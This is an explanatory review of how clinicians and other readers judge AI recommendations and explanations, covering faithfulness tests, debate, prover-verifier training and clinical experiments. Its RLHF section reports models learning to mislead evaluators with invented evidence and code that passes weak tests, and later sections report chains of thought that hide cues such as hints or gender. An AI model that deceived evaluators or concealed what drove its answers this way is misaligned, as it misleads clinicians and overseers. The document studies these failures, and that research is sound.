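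### Reasoning models and professional readers

Both experiments used models that are now old, and neither tested long chains of thought. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) tested them with people who could not check the answers. People were more likely to accept an answer, whether or not it was correct, when they saw the model's chain of thought or an explanation written afterwards. Over-reliance on rationales is therefore not limited to early ChatGPT, and seeing the model's working does not seem to prevent it.

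People do much better when they can check the answer themselves. In *ReTrace* (2025), which tests visual displays of reasoning traces, participants judged correctness accurately in 17 of 18 cases with the plain text of the trace, and in 16 and 17 of 18 with the two visual displays. The questions were easy and had clear answers, so the participants may not have needed the trace.

Long traces are also tiring to read. People interviewed for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) found them repetitive and poorly organised, and had trouble following the reasoning when the model corrected itself or changed direction. Some checked the initial plan, others checked the key assumptions, and one looked for errors where the model kept repeating itself. Several searched the web or compared the steps with what they already knew, so they decided using evidence from outside the trace. A ward doctor with a dozen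 patients to see in a morning is unlikely to read several pages of reasoning.

*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) studies how people react to chains of thought with errors such as missing, inconsistent or invented steps. Participants' trust tended to depend on whether they agreed with the answer, even when the reasoning was faulty. This is a problem for case-level review, because a doctor is least likely to examine the reasoning behind a recommendation that fits what he already believes.

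Most of this evidence comes from online workers, not professionals deciding about cases in their own field. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* tested 46 physicians. When their first answer was right and the model's was wrong, they kept their own 92% of the time if no citation seemed to support the model, but only 35% of the time if one did. Apparent support also raised the rate at which they adopted right advice from 34% to 77%. Among both these physicians and online workers who read explanations, material that supports an answer moves people towards it, and only some of them find out whether the support is any good.

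### Training on human approval

Developers may make this problem worse if they train models to win approval. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three things that training might reward: whether the answer is correct, which can take experts a long time to establish; whether a person with limited time judges it correct; and the score from an automatic substitute for that person. RLHF usually rewards the third because human judgments are expensive. If people tend to accept well-written but wrong arguments, the substitute will learn to reward such arguments, and the model will learn to write them.

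The team trained small language models on two tasks. The first was to answer questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and argue for the chosen answers. The second was to write programs, with a reward that depended on passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own. The team then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computer science students to judge outputs from before and after training, with three minutes for each answer and 10 for each program.

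Training barely improved correctness, but people approved more of the outputs. The share of wrong outputs that they accepted rose sharply:

| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

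After training, the model's wrong answers were harder to catch. Before training, the model might begin by defending one option and end by defending the other. The trained model argued more consistently and invented more believable evidence. It also wrote less readable programs. One passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but its faults were easier to find.

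In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reviewed the study's code. They concluded that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and especially easy for the model to exploit, and that these bugs may account for much of the result. When they corrected the problems in one of the three settings and repeated the experiment, they found no support for the original claim. They do not dispute the general idea that rewarding approval creates an incentive to mislead.

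The percentages are therefore a poor guide to what ordinary RLHF does. They are better evidence about readers, because people accepted these wrong answers, whatever bugs the training had. Experienced readers who used their full three minutes, and students who could run the programs, accepted wrong outputs more often when those outputs no longer had obvious signs of error.

### Training for solutions that a weaker model can check

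Rewarding only correct answers can also make solutions harder to judge. Kirchner and colleagues trained a model from the GPT-4 family this way on primary-school mathematics problems. The model became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate. On different tasks, however, Wen and colleagues found that a model they rewarded for real correctness misled evaluators far less often when it was wrong. The effect probably depends on whether the answer has to include an argument that somebody will read.

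Kirchner and colleagues then tried to train for legibility directly, through a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. Ideally, the prover always gives correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and no similar prover can make the verifier accept a wrong one. These requirements resemble those for a certificate, such as a finished three-colour map.

Training alternates between the two models. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. The prover then writes solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role it should be correct and convincing, and in the sneaky role it should be wrong and convincing. Its reward is

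R = s × V if V > 0, and −1 otherwise,

where V is the verifier's score minus the average score for solutions to the same problem in the same role. The sign s is +1 if the solution suits the role and −1 if it doesn't. A correct solution that scores 0.4 above average earns 0.4 in the helpful role and loses 0.4 in the sneaky role. Any solution that fails to convince more than average gets −1. In the next round, the verifier trains on the new solutions, including the sneaky ones that fooled it, so the same tricks work less well.

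After several rounds, the helpful prover solved many more problems than the original model, and people could judge its solutions about as accurately as the original's. It was still less accurate than the model trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. The sneaky solutions also became harder for people to catch, though only in a pilot that the team considers potentially flawed. Training worked with verifiers that used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power, but went badly with one that used a ten-thousandth and with one that matched the prover.

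Solutions written so that a small model could check them were also easier for people to judge, which is encouraging. But the method needs a large supply of problems with known answers. A hospital could use the outcomes of past patients as answers, but a patient who did well at home may have been lucky. The method was also tested on primary-school problems, which contain all the facts required to solve them. A patient's record may lack the fact that mattered, such as whether the patient knew what day it was, and the verifier would have no way to ask.

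Kirchner and colleagues suggest that developers could avoid the legibility tax by letting the model reason in whatever way works best and then having it write a justification for the reader. For case-level review, this seems a better goal than making the chain of thought itself readable. The reader could check the justification even if it revealed little about how the model found its answer.

### Debate before a human judge

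Another approach is to have a second model argue against the first. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using questions about science fiction stories. Each question had a right answer and a tempting wrong one. The models could read the story but the human judges couldn't. In a debate, two copies of a model defended different answers over three rounds, and each could criticise the other's arguments. For comparison, the study also had a single model defend one answer, which was wrong half the time, while the judge or another model could question it.

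The judges chose the right answer 60% of the time when they saw only the question and the two answers, 78% after hearing from one adviser, and 88% after a debate. Their confidence was also a fair guide to their accuracy. They were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were right.

Model judges were more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a single adviser was more persuasive. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) replicated the first finding with models trained specifically to debate, again using model judges. These results give some reason to think skill at arguing is less dangerous when someone equally skilled argues the other side. The human judges, however, evaluated arguments from GPT-4-Turbo, and current models might defend wrong answers much better.

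In earlier experiments, reported in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired experienced writers to argue for a right and a wrong answer to a question about a story, and to select up to three supporting extracts from it. Then 194 online workers had 90 seconds to choose an answer. All of them could look at the story, some also saw the extracts, and others saw both the extracts and the arguments. Workers did better with the extracts, but adding the arguments gave no further improvement.

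Adding a round of counter-arguments did not clearly help judges either. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues tested this in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), because the earlier arguments might have failed only because neither writer had replied to the other. They used 16 judges who had done well in a pilot. With the story and extracts alone, judges were right 74.8% of the time, wrong 17.5% of the time, and otherwise abstained. With arguments and counter-arguments as well, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The arguments made even less difference when the team changed the payments to encourage abstaining.

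These results conflict less than they seem to. Khan and colleagues compared reading a debate with having no information about the story, so the 28-point gain includes the benefit of the quotations. Parrish and colleagues measured how much arguments help someone who already has the extracts and a little time with the story. When Khan and colleagues separated quotations from arguments, with a model as judge, accuracy was highest with quotations alone, lower with both, and lowest with arguments alone. Free-form arguments gave the side defending the wrong answer more opportunity to mislead. The evidence for quotations is therefore stronger than the evidence for debate, although debate still did better than a single adviser who could also quote the story.

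The quotations were useful because the judges didn't have to trust them. A program marked each quotation that exactly matched the story. Khan and colleagues limit their conclusion to tasks in which debaters can supply evidence of this kind, since otherwise the losing side could invent a different story. Many professional questions qualify, such as whether a contract allows early termination, whether a guideline lists a drug for a condition, or whether a bank statement shows a missed payment. But a loan officer can't determine from quotations whether an applicant will repay.

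A debate about the woman with pneumonia would fall somewhere in between. A model arguing for admission could quote the guideline's criterion about confusion, and the doctor might then talk to her. Neither model could quote evidence that she is confused, because nobody has written it down yet.

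## How can one test whether an explanation matches what the model did?

The doctor can check a rationale against the patient but not against the network, so he can't tell whether it is faithful. Researchers can test this in several ways. In most, they change the model or its input and check whether the output or the explanation changes as it should if the explanation is faithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg reject asking experts whether an explanation looks right, because this measures how plausible the explanation is rather than whether it matches what the model did. Comparing the explanation with evidence that people have marked as important has the same problem, since people mark what the model ought to have used. Jacovi and Goldberg also want researchers to test models that developers call interpretable by design, instead of taking the developers' word for it.

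People's ratings do not even show which explanations help them understand a model. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) found that people's ratings of explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them anticipate a model's outputs.

### Randomising the model

A network's weights hold what it has learned, so replacing them with random numbers should change an explanation of its output. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on heatmaps for image networks in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They randomised the weights layer by layer, starting nearest the output, and compared each new heatmap with the original. They also trained a network to memorise shuffled labels for its training images, and compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

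Heatmaps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when the team randomised the network's layers, as they should. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient method that discards negative signals. Its heatmaps stayed almost the same regardless of how many layers the team randomised. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that outlines objects without using a trained model. On a chest X-ray, such a map might outline the heart and ribs whatever the network had learned.

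With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the team had randomised several of the network's layers, although the pattern of positive and negative scores no longer resembled the original. Someone looking at the picture could easily have missed that the network no longer worked.

The result of this test can depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used specially designed tasks, including some in which an image contained several objects but only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test. Passing is also weak evidence of faithfulness, because a program that converted the weights into meaningless speckle would pass by producing a different picture for every network.

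### Deleting what the explanation highlights

If certain words produced an output, removing them should change it, and those words alone should be enough to reproduce it. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turn these two expectations into scores:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone),

where x is the text, r is the highlighted part, and m is the probability that the model gives to its original answer. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and a sufficiency score near zero.

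Suppose a model reads the nurses' notes, gives a probability of 0.90 that a patient can go home, and highlights "slept well, ate breakfast". Without those words the probability falls to 0.50, a drop of 0.40, which is the comprehensiveness score. With only those words it falls to 0.85, a drop of 0.05, which is the sufficiency score. The highlighting looks faithful because the first drop is large and the second is small. If the probability were 0.88 without the words and 0.45 with only the words, the scores would be 0.02 and 0.45, and the model would seem to have relied on something else.

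DeYoung and colleagues compared several ways of scoring words, including attention weights, which are numbers inside a network that control how much it draws on each word. These are the results for film reviews, averaged over different amounts of highlighting:

| Method | Agreement with words people marked | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
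| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random scores | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention agreed best with people, and LIME agreed with them barely more than random scores did, but LIME did better on both tests of faithfulness. A developer who chose the method that agreed best with people would have chosen one less faithful than LIME.

Deletion can make a faithful explanation look unfaithful when the input contains the same information twice. If the notes also mention a good appetite, removing "ate breakfast" may not change the output, even if the model used both. Deletion can also make an unfaithful explanation look faithful, because text with missing words is unlike the training data, and the output may change for that reason alone.

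### Deleting and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how serious the problem of unfamiliar inputs can be. Their network classified 76.7% of ordinary photographs correctly, but only 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a uniform colour. Networks trained from scratch on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.5%. Most of the useful information was evidently still there, and the first network had failed mainly because the altered photographs were unlike those it was trained on.

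One proposed test involves retraining. An explanation method ranks the pixels of every training and test image, researchers blank out the highest-ranked ones, and they train new networks on the altered images. The better the ranking, the more accuracy should fall. Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than choosing pixels at random, and often did worse. Two methods that combine many noisy copies of a heatmap, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did much better than random.

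Retraining solves one problem but creates another, since the new network is not the one that produced the explanation. If a hospital deleted the lactate field and retrained the ward's network, the new network might learn to use some other missing test and be just as accurate. That would not show that the original had ignored lactate. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also found that the test's scores have a persistent bias related to blurriness. Because the test averages over a whole dataset, it can help a developer choose an explanation method but can't show whether the heatmap for one patient is faithful.

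### Predicting the model's next answer

An explanation is simulatable if it helps someone predict what the model will do. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes two ways to test this. In forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. This can be too easy, because an explanation that ends "early discharge is reasonable" reveals the output. In counterfactual simulation, people see the input, output and explanation for one case and predict the output for an altered version of that case.

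*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) sets two requirements for such explanations. They should be precise, so that the predictions people draw from them about the model are right, and they should generalise to inputs that people have not seen. "Her urea is normal" may be precise, but it gives people little help in predicting the model's output for a patient with fast breathing.

Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation on people and found clear evidence of a benefit in very few cases. LIME helped with tabular data, and a prototype method helped in counterfactual simulation.

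Recent language models do better. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all of which have since had successors. A model answered a question, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted its answer for a real case from the same dataset that differed in at most two details, with and without the explanation. The score is

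gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If the predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, or 30%. Across the 18 models, gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. This makes it less likely that just any sensible paragraph would have worked as well.

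But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations helped both people and language models predict a model's answers, but the benefit varied with how the researchers altered the cases. Using language models as predictors is risky. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that they can bypass the explanation. For example, they may predict another model's answer from general knowledge, in which case the test reveals little about the explanation.

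### Planting a hint

Researchers can also add something to a question that is likely to change the model's answer, then check whether its explanation mentions the addition. They ask a language model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different option. If the model switches to that option, the hint almost certainly caused the change, so a complete explanation would mention it.

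*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes the main earlier results. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer supposedly suggested by an expert. These features changed models' answers without appearing in their chains of thought. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long chain of thought is not necessarily complete.

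Young then repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions, and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but in only 28.6% of the final answers. Doctors often see only the final answer, so they could miss most of these mentions. The exact rates are uncertain because they depend on what counts as a mention. When Young earlier applied three ways of deciding this to the same cases, the results differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

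The same thing happens with medical questions. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) took 100 exam questions and added a line to each saying that one option was correct. When that option was wrong, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it in 74% to 85% of tests. Claude's explanations mentioned the added line in about half of these tests, while the other two models' explanations almost never did.

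Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a rationale which leaves out a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, since no short text can describe everything a network computes. They found that models mentioned the hint more often when allowed more computation to answer, up to 90% of the time in some settings. They also found that a hint can influence the answer through the written reasoning even if the reasoning never mentions it.

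This is a good defence of the reasoning that does appear in the text, but it is less reassuring for a doctor. If a rationale leaves out the cue that produced a wrong answer, it hardly matters to the doctor whether the rationale is called incomplete or unfaithful.

Mayne and colleagues object instead that hint tests will become uninformative as models stop falling for hints. The medical results suggest that the models Afolabi and colleagues tested still fell for them. But the hint in that study was unusually direct, and a model that follows a plain statement of the correct answer is not necessarily reasoning badly.

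### Changing a concept in the question

Hints are artificial, and a doctor would rather know whether the facts in a rationale are the ones that affected the recommendation. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) tests this by changing one fact at a time. In one example, GPT-3.5 chose between two candidates for a nursing job and picked the woman 74% of the time. After the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it picked the other candidate, now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and character but never gender.

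Their method has three steps:

1. A second language model lists the concepts in a question, such as the patient's vital signs, and writes versions in which each concept is different or missing.
2. The researchers put every version to the model many times and measure how much its answers shift.
3. They count how often the explanations present each concept as a reason, and calculate the correlation between these rates and the shifts. A correlation of 1 means that the explanations cite concepts in proportion to their effects.

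They measure the shift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

effect = Σ p′(y) ln[p′(y)/p(y)],

where p(y) is the probability of answer y to the original question and p′(y) its probability after the change. If a model recommends discharge 90% of the time, and only 50% of the time without the respiratory rate, the effect is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. If it still recommends discharge 90% of the time, the effect is zero.

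On 30 medical exam questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. The sample is small, and the 90% interval for Claude runs from 0.01 to 0.59. One question concerned a 19-year-old who had collapsed at cheerleading practice and was refusing food. Her mental state on arrival affected Claude's answers more than any other concept (0.32), but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07.

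The results of two tests from 2026 look worse. Afolabi and colleagues removed the content of one reasoning step at a time from the question, and only about 10% of the removals changed the answer. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) asked six models, most of them small, to name the clinical concepts behind their answers, then removed each concept from the question. Only 23.3% of the removals changed the answer (21.2% for correct answers and 39.8% for incorrect ones).

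Bolla and colleagues suggest that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards. That may be true, but a well-written exam question usually contains several clues to the same diagnosis. A careful doctor who used all of them and reported her reasoning accurately would also keep her answer if one clue were removed.

Some of the changes may not be due to the missing concept either. When the researchers only reworded the questions, the models changed their answers about 22% of the time on average, almost as often as when a cited concept was missing. To show that a concept mattered, a test has to allow for how often the answer would have changed anyway. Matton and colleagues handle this better by collecting 50 answers to each version.

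### Does the doctor need a faithful explanation?

Fok and Weld argue that for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than whether the explanation lets the person verify the answer. People often solve a problem by intuition and then work out an argument for the solution. Others can check that argument even though it doesn't describe how the solution was found. A list of all the weights in a large linear model is faithful, but someone with little time can't use it. They accept that faithful explanations may help people learn over time what a system does well.

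An unfaithful explanation can hide the cue that caused the error. A manager who read GPT-3.5's explanations would have compared the candidates' skills and had no reason to suspect that gender was involved.

Both arguments apply to the woman with pneumonia. Suppose the doctor's chart passes every test in this section and correctly shows which inputs lowered her estimated risk. Her confusion and faster breathing still make the recommendation wrong, but a faithful chart can't show them because neither was an input to the network.

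Suppose instead that she is recovering well. She is alert, her respiratory rate really is 18, and nobody ordered a lactate test because nobody was worried. The network relies heavily on the missing test and correctly labels her low risk. The rationale reads "Alert, respiratory rate 18, urea normal, CURB65 score 1, so consider discharge." It is unfaithful, because the network had no data on her alertness and never calculated the score. But the doctor can confirm all of it in a few minutes, and the guideline supports the conclusion. If he had seen the real reason, he might have rejected a good recommendation because it seemed to be based on a gap in the records. Fok and Weld seem right about this case.

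The answer changes if the laboratory lost her lactate sample and the result would have been dangerously high. She still looks well, and the doctor can still confirm every statement in the rationale, but nothing on the screen gives him a reason to think about lactate. The faithful chart would have shown him that the missing result had lowered the estimate, and he could have repeated the test.

Faithfulness can therefore matter in a single decision if the model's mistake comes from something the recipient could check but would not otherwise think of. It helps much less if nobody can interpret the cue, like whatever reveals race in an X-ray. It also doesn't matter if the explanation itself proves the answer correct, as a valid route through a maze does, because then a hidden cue can't make the answer wrong. Medical rationales rarely do this, because they give some reasons for an answer and there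 may be other reasons against it.

### Who can run these tests?

The doctor can't run most of these tests. Randomising a network requires access to its weights, and retraining requires the training data as well. Hooker and colleagues trained 2,700 networks, five on each of 540 altered datasets. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) proposes a detector that follows the computation through a model's layers as the model writes each piece of its reasoning. A hospital that rents a model over the internet normally can't access those layers.

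Anyone who can send the model questions can run hint tests and concept tests, so an auditor or a hospital's own technical staff could do so without the developer's help. The tests still require many questions, many repetitions and someone to check the altered cases. The doctor could rerun the software with a corrected respiratory rate, but he will not have time to collect 50 answers to each version of one patient's record.

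The recipient of a recommendation would usually have to rely on someone else's test results, and these mostly describe averages. If he learns that about 7% of a model's explanations are highly misleading, he still doesn't know whether the one he received is. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest measuring how faithful explanations are for particular kinds of input, or even for single inputs, which would be more useful to him. In a preliminary result of this kind, Mayne and colleagues found that explanations tended to be more informative when the model stated higher confidence in its answer. But they caution that their measure may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case.

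## How often do clinicians catch wrong recommendations in experiments?

Tests of an explanation's faithfulness don't show whether a doctor would notice a wrong recommendation. To find that out, researchers have to give doctors wrong recommendations and count how many they reject. Several teams have done this, and their results differ widely. In one experiment, physicians reached the right diagnosis only a quarter of the time when the advice was wrong. In another, intensive-care doctors stopped 83% of dangerous doses. Explanations seldom made a clear difference.

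### What such an experiment needs

A good model makes few errors, so researchers usually take cases with known answers and make some of the recommendations wrong. The pilot study in *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only correct advice. A clinician who agreed with everything would have had a perfect score, so the study could not show whether explanations increased over-reliance, as the paper acknowledges.

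The experiment also needs some decisions made without the model, because a clinician who gives a wrong answer after wrong advice may have been misled, or the case may be hard. To measure the explanation's effect, researchers have to give some clinicians the same recommendation without an explanation.

Researchers should report clinicians' accuracy separately for right and wrong advice, because a gain on one can mask a loss on the other in the average. Something very close to this happened in an experiment on antidepressants.

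### Choosing an antidepressant

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues asked 220 American clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists, to choose drugs for invented patients with depression. Each description included a drug that had already failed and a condition that made some other drugs unsuitable. Five specialists had rated 24 antidepressants for each patient as a best (1 point), fair (0.5) or worst (0) choice. A clinician's score was the specialists' most common rating of the chosen drug.

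Every clinician saw 17 cases in random order. Five had no recommendation, and 12 had one that the team had made up. A third of these recommendations were for a drug that the specialists had rated worst. The recommendations came with no explanation, a placebo (a statement that they were based on patients' diagnostic codes), four features of the patient's history that had supposedly contributed, or prescribing rules, such as favouring sedating drugs for patients with insomnia.

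Clinicians scored 0.357 on average without recommendations, 0.384 when the recommendation was right and 0.299 when it was wrong. Only the drop with wrong recommendations was statistically significant. Right recommendations were twice as common, so the gain of 0.027 on each almost cancelled the loss of 0.058 on each wrong one, and the average score with recommendations was 0.356. If the model had been wrong less often, the same behaviour would have raised the average, making the harm from wrong recommendations even harder to notice.

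When the recommendation was wrong, clinicians scored 0.298 with no explanation, 0.311 with the placebo, 0.327 with the prescribing rules and 0.262 with the patient's features. Only the score with features was significantly below what clinicians scored alone, and the differences between the explanations could be due to chance. Still, it would make sense for the rules to do best. One wrong recommendation was venlafaxine for a patient with hypertensive heart disease, for whom published guidelines make it a less preferred choice. A rule about heart disease would reveal this problem, which would be missing from a list of features that favour the drug.

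The clinicians did not seem to notice that they were doing worse. They rated their confidence at 3.67 out of 5 without a recommendation and 3.62 after a wrong one.

The clinicians relied too much on wrong advice, but they also made little use of good advice. The simulated model alone would have scored 0.667, so a clinician who accepted every recommendation would have nearly doubled the average score.

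### Explanations meant to give the model away

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants reviewed information about patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, examination findings, blood results and chest X-rays. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

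The participants saw two patients without a model, to establish a baseline, and then six with a model's predictions. The predictions came from a standard model for three of those six patients and from a systematically biased one for the other three. About half of the participants also saw explanations that highlighted parts of the X-ray.

University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model whose explanations showed that it used low bone density in patients over 80, a factor irrelevant to the diagnosis. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team considered these explanations obvious and had expected participants to notice them and stop relying on the model.

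| What clinicians saw | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 73.0% | – |
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

With the biased model, explanations may have improved accuracy slightly, by an estimated 2.3 percentage points (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2). Even an improvement of 7.2 points would have left clinicians less accurate than they were with no model. The biased model lowered accuracy mostly because clinicians more often diagnosed conditions that the patients didn't have.

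The students in the husky experiment did much better, but they only had to decide whether to trust a classifier. These clinicians had to diagnose a patient, and they could not tell from a highlighted bone whether the patient had pneumonia.

### Boxes and typical cases on chest X-rays

In a 2022 experiment, 220 physicians in the United States each diagnosed eight chest X-rays with help from a simulated AI system. Of the physicians, 132 were radiologists and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. Three-quarters were still in training as residents. The physicians examined each X-ray on their own before seeing the suggested diagnosis, which they could accept, edit or reject. Two of the eight suggestions were wrong.

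One group saw boxes around the parts of the X-ray that had supposedly led to the diagnosis. The other saw a typical X-ray of the suggested condition, a simple form of exemplar retrieval. Three experienced radiologists prepared both kinds of explanation to resemble the output of a real system.

When the suggestion was right, physicians were correct 92.8% of the time with boxes and 85.3% with typical X-rays. When it was wrong, they were correct 23.6% of the time with boxes and 26.1% with typical X-rays, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Physicians agreed with the suggestion more readily when they saw boxes, whether or not it was right. They spent an average of 19 seconds on advice with boxes and 23 seconds on that with typical X-rays.

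The experiment had no group without advice, so it can't show how many of the wrong diagnoses the advice caused. Some cases were hard. Only 54% of physicians diagnosed a rib fracture even when the system correctly suggested one, and 14% did when it wrongly suggested a lung nodule. But the advice clearly mattered in easier cases too. For one patient with pneumonia, 95% of physicians were correct after the right suggestion and 53% after the wrong one.

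### Dangerous doses in a simulated ward

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) describes a more realistic test. Thirty-eight intensive-care doctors entered, one at a time, a simulated ward with a patient mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a researcher. The simulated patients had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctors chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure before seeing the doses an AI system recommended.

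The screen also showed four explanations together: how much better the recommendation was supposed to be than the alternatives, how it would change the risk of death, the five most important inputs, and the three most influential training cases. Each doctor saw four safe recommendations and two that were far too high or too low, and said whether they would stop each one if the system were about to carry it out automatically.

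Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92% for the unsafe ones, but that figure includes doctors who asked for a senior colleague's opinion without stopping the recommendation. When the nurse then followed a script to try to talk doctors out of their decision, they changed their dose only 5% of the time.

This is the best detection rate in any of these experiments, though the doctors also stopped many safe doses. If a better model gave an unsafe dose in 1 of 20 cases, doctors who behaved the same way would stop about 42 unsafe doses and 276 safe ones in every 1,000 cases. But stopping a safe dose may do little harm, because the doctor's own dose may also be safe.

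It is less clear that the explanations contributed to this. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analysed where 19 of the doctors looked, using glasses that track eye movements. The doctors' eyes rested on the AI screen an average of 962 times in unsafe cases and 704 times in safe ones. Almost all of the difference came from looks at the recommendation itself. Their eyes rested on each explanation an average of 94 times in unsafe cases and 75 times in safe ones, and the sample was too small to tell whether this difference was real.

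Festor and colleagues also report that the doctors did not look back at the monitor or chart more often after an unsafe recommendation than after a safe one. This is probably because they had just chosen a dose themselves and could see at once that the recommended dose was far from it.

Doctors rated the explanations fairly useful overall, at 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, but their ratings of individual explanations did not correlate with how much they looked at each one. A developer who asked doctors which explanation to keep would therefore learn little about which one they used.

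Festor and colleagues also measured how far the doctors moved towards the advice:

influence = (final dose − first dose) / (recommended dose − first dose).

If a doctor first chose a dose of 0.10, saw a recommendation of 0.50 and settled on 0.18, the recommendation's influence would be 0.08/0.40, or 0.2. Influence did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations. Some doctors may therefore have refused a dangerous dose but still moved slightly towards it, and a count of stopped recommendations would not show that shift.

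### Errors in language models' advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations along with their usual resources. Half received recommendations without errors. The other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

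Three physicians graded the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each participant was in. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. The participating physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. The flawed-advice group's averages include three cases in which it received good advice. If it did as well as the other group on those three, its first choice was correct in about 62% of the cases with planted errors.

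According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was probably larger than the average across all participants. Because the trial had no group without AI, it can show that flawed advice is worse than good advice, but not that it is worse than no advice.

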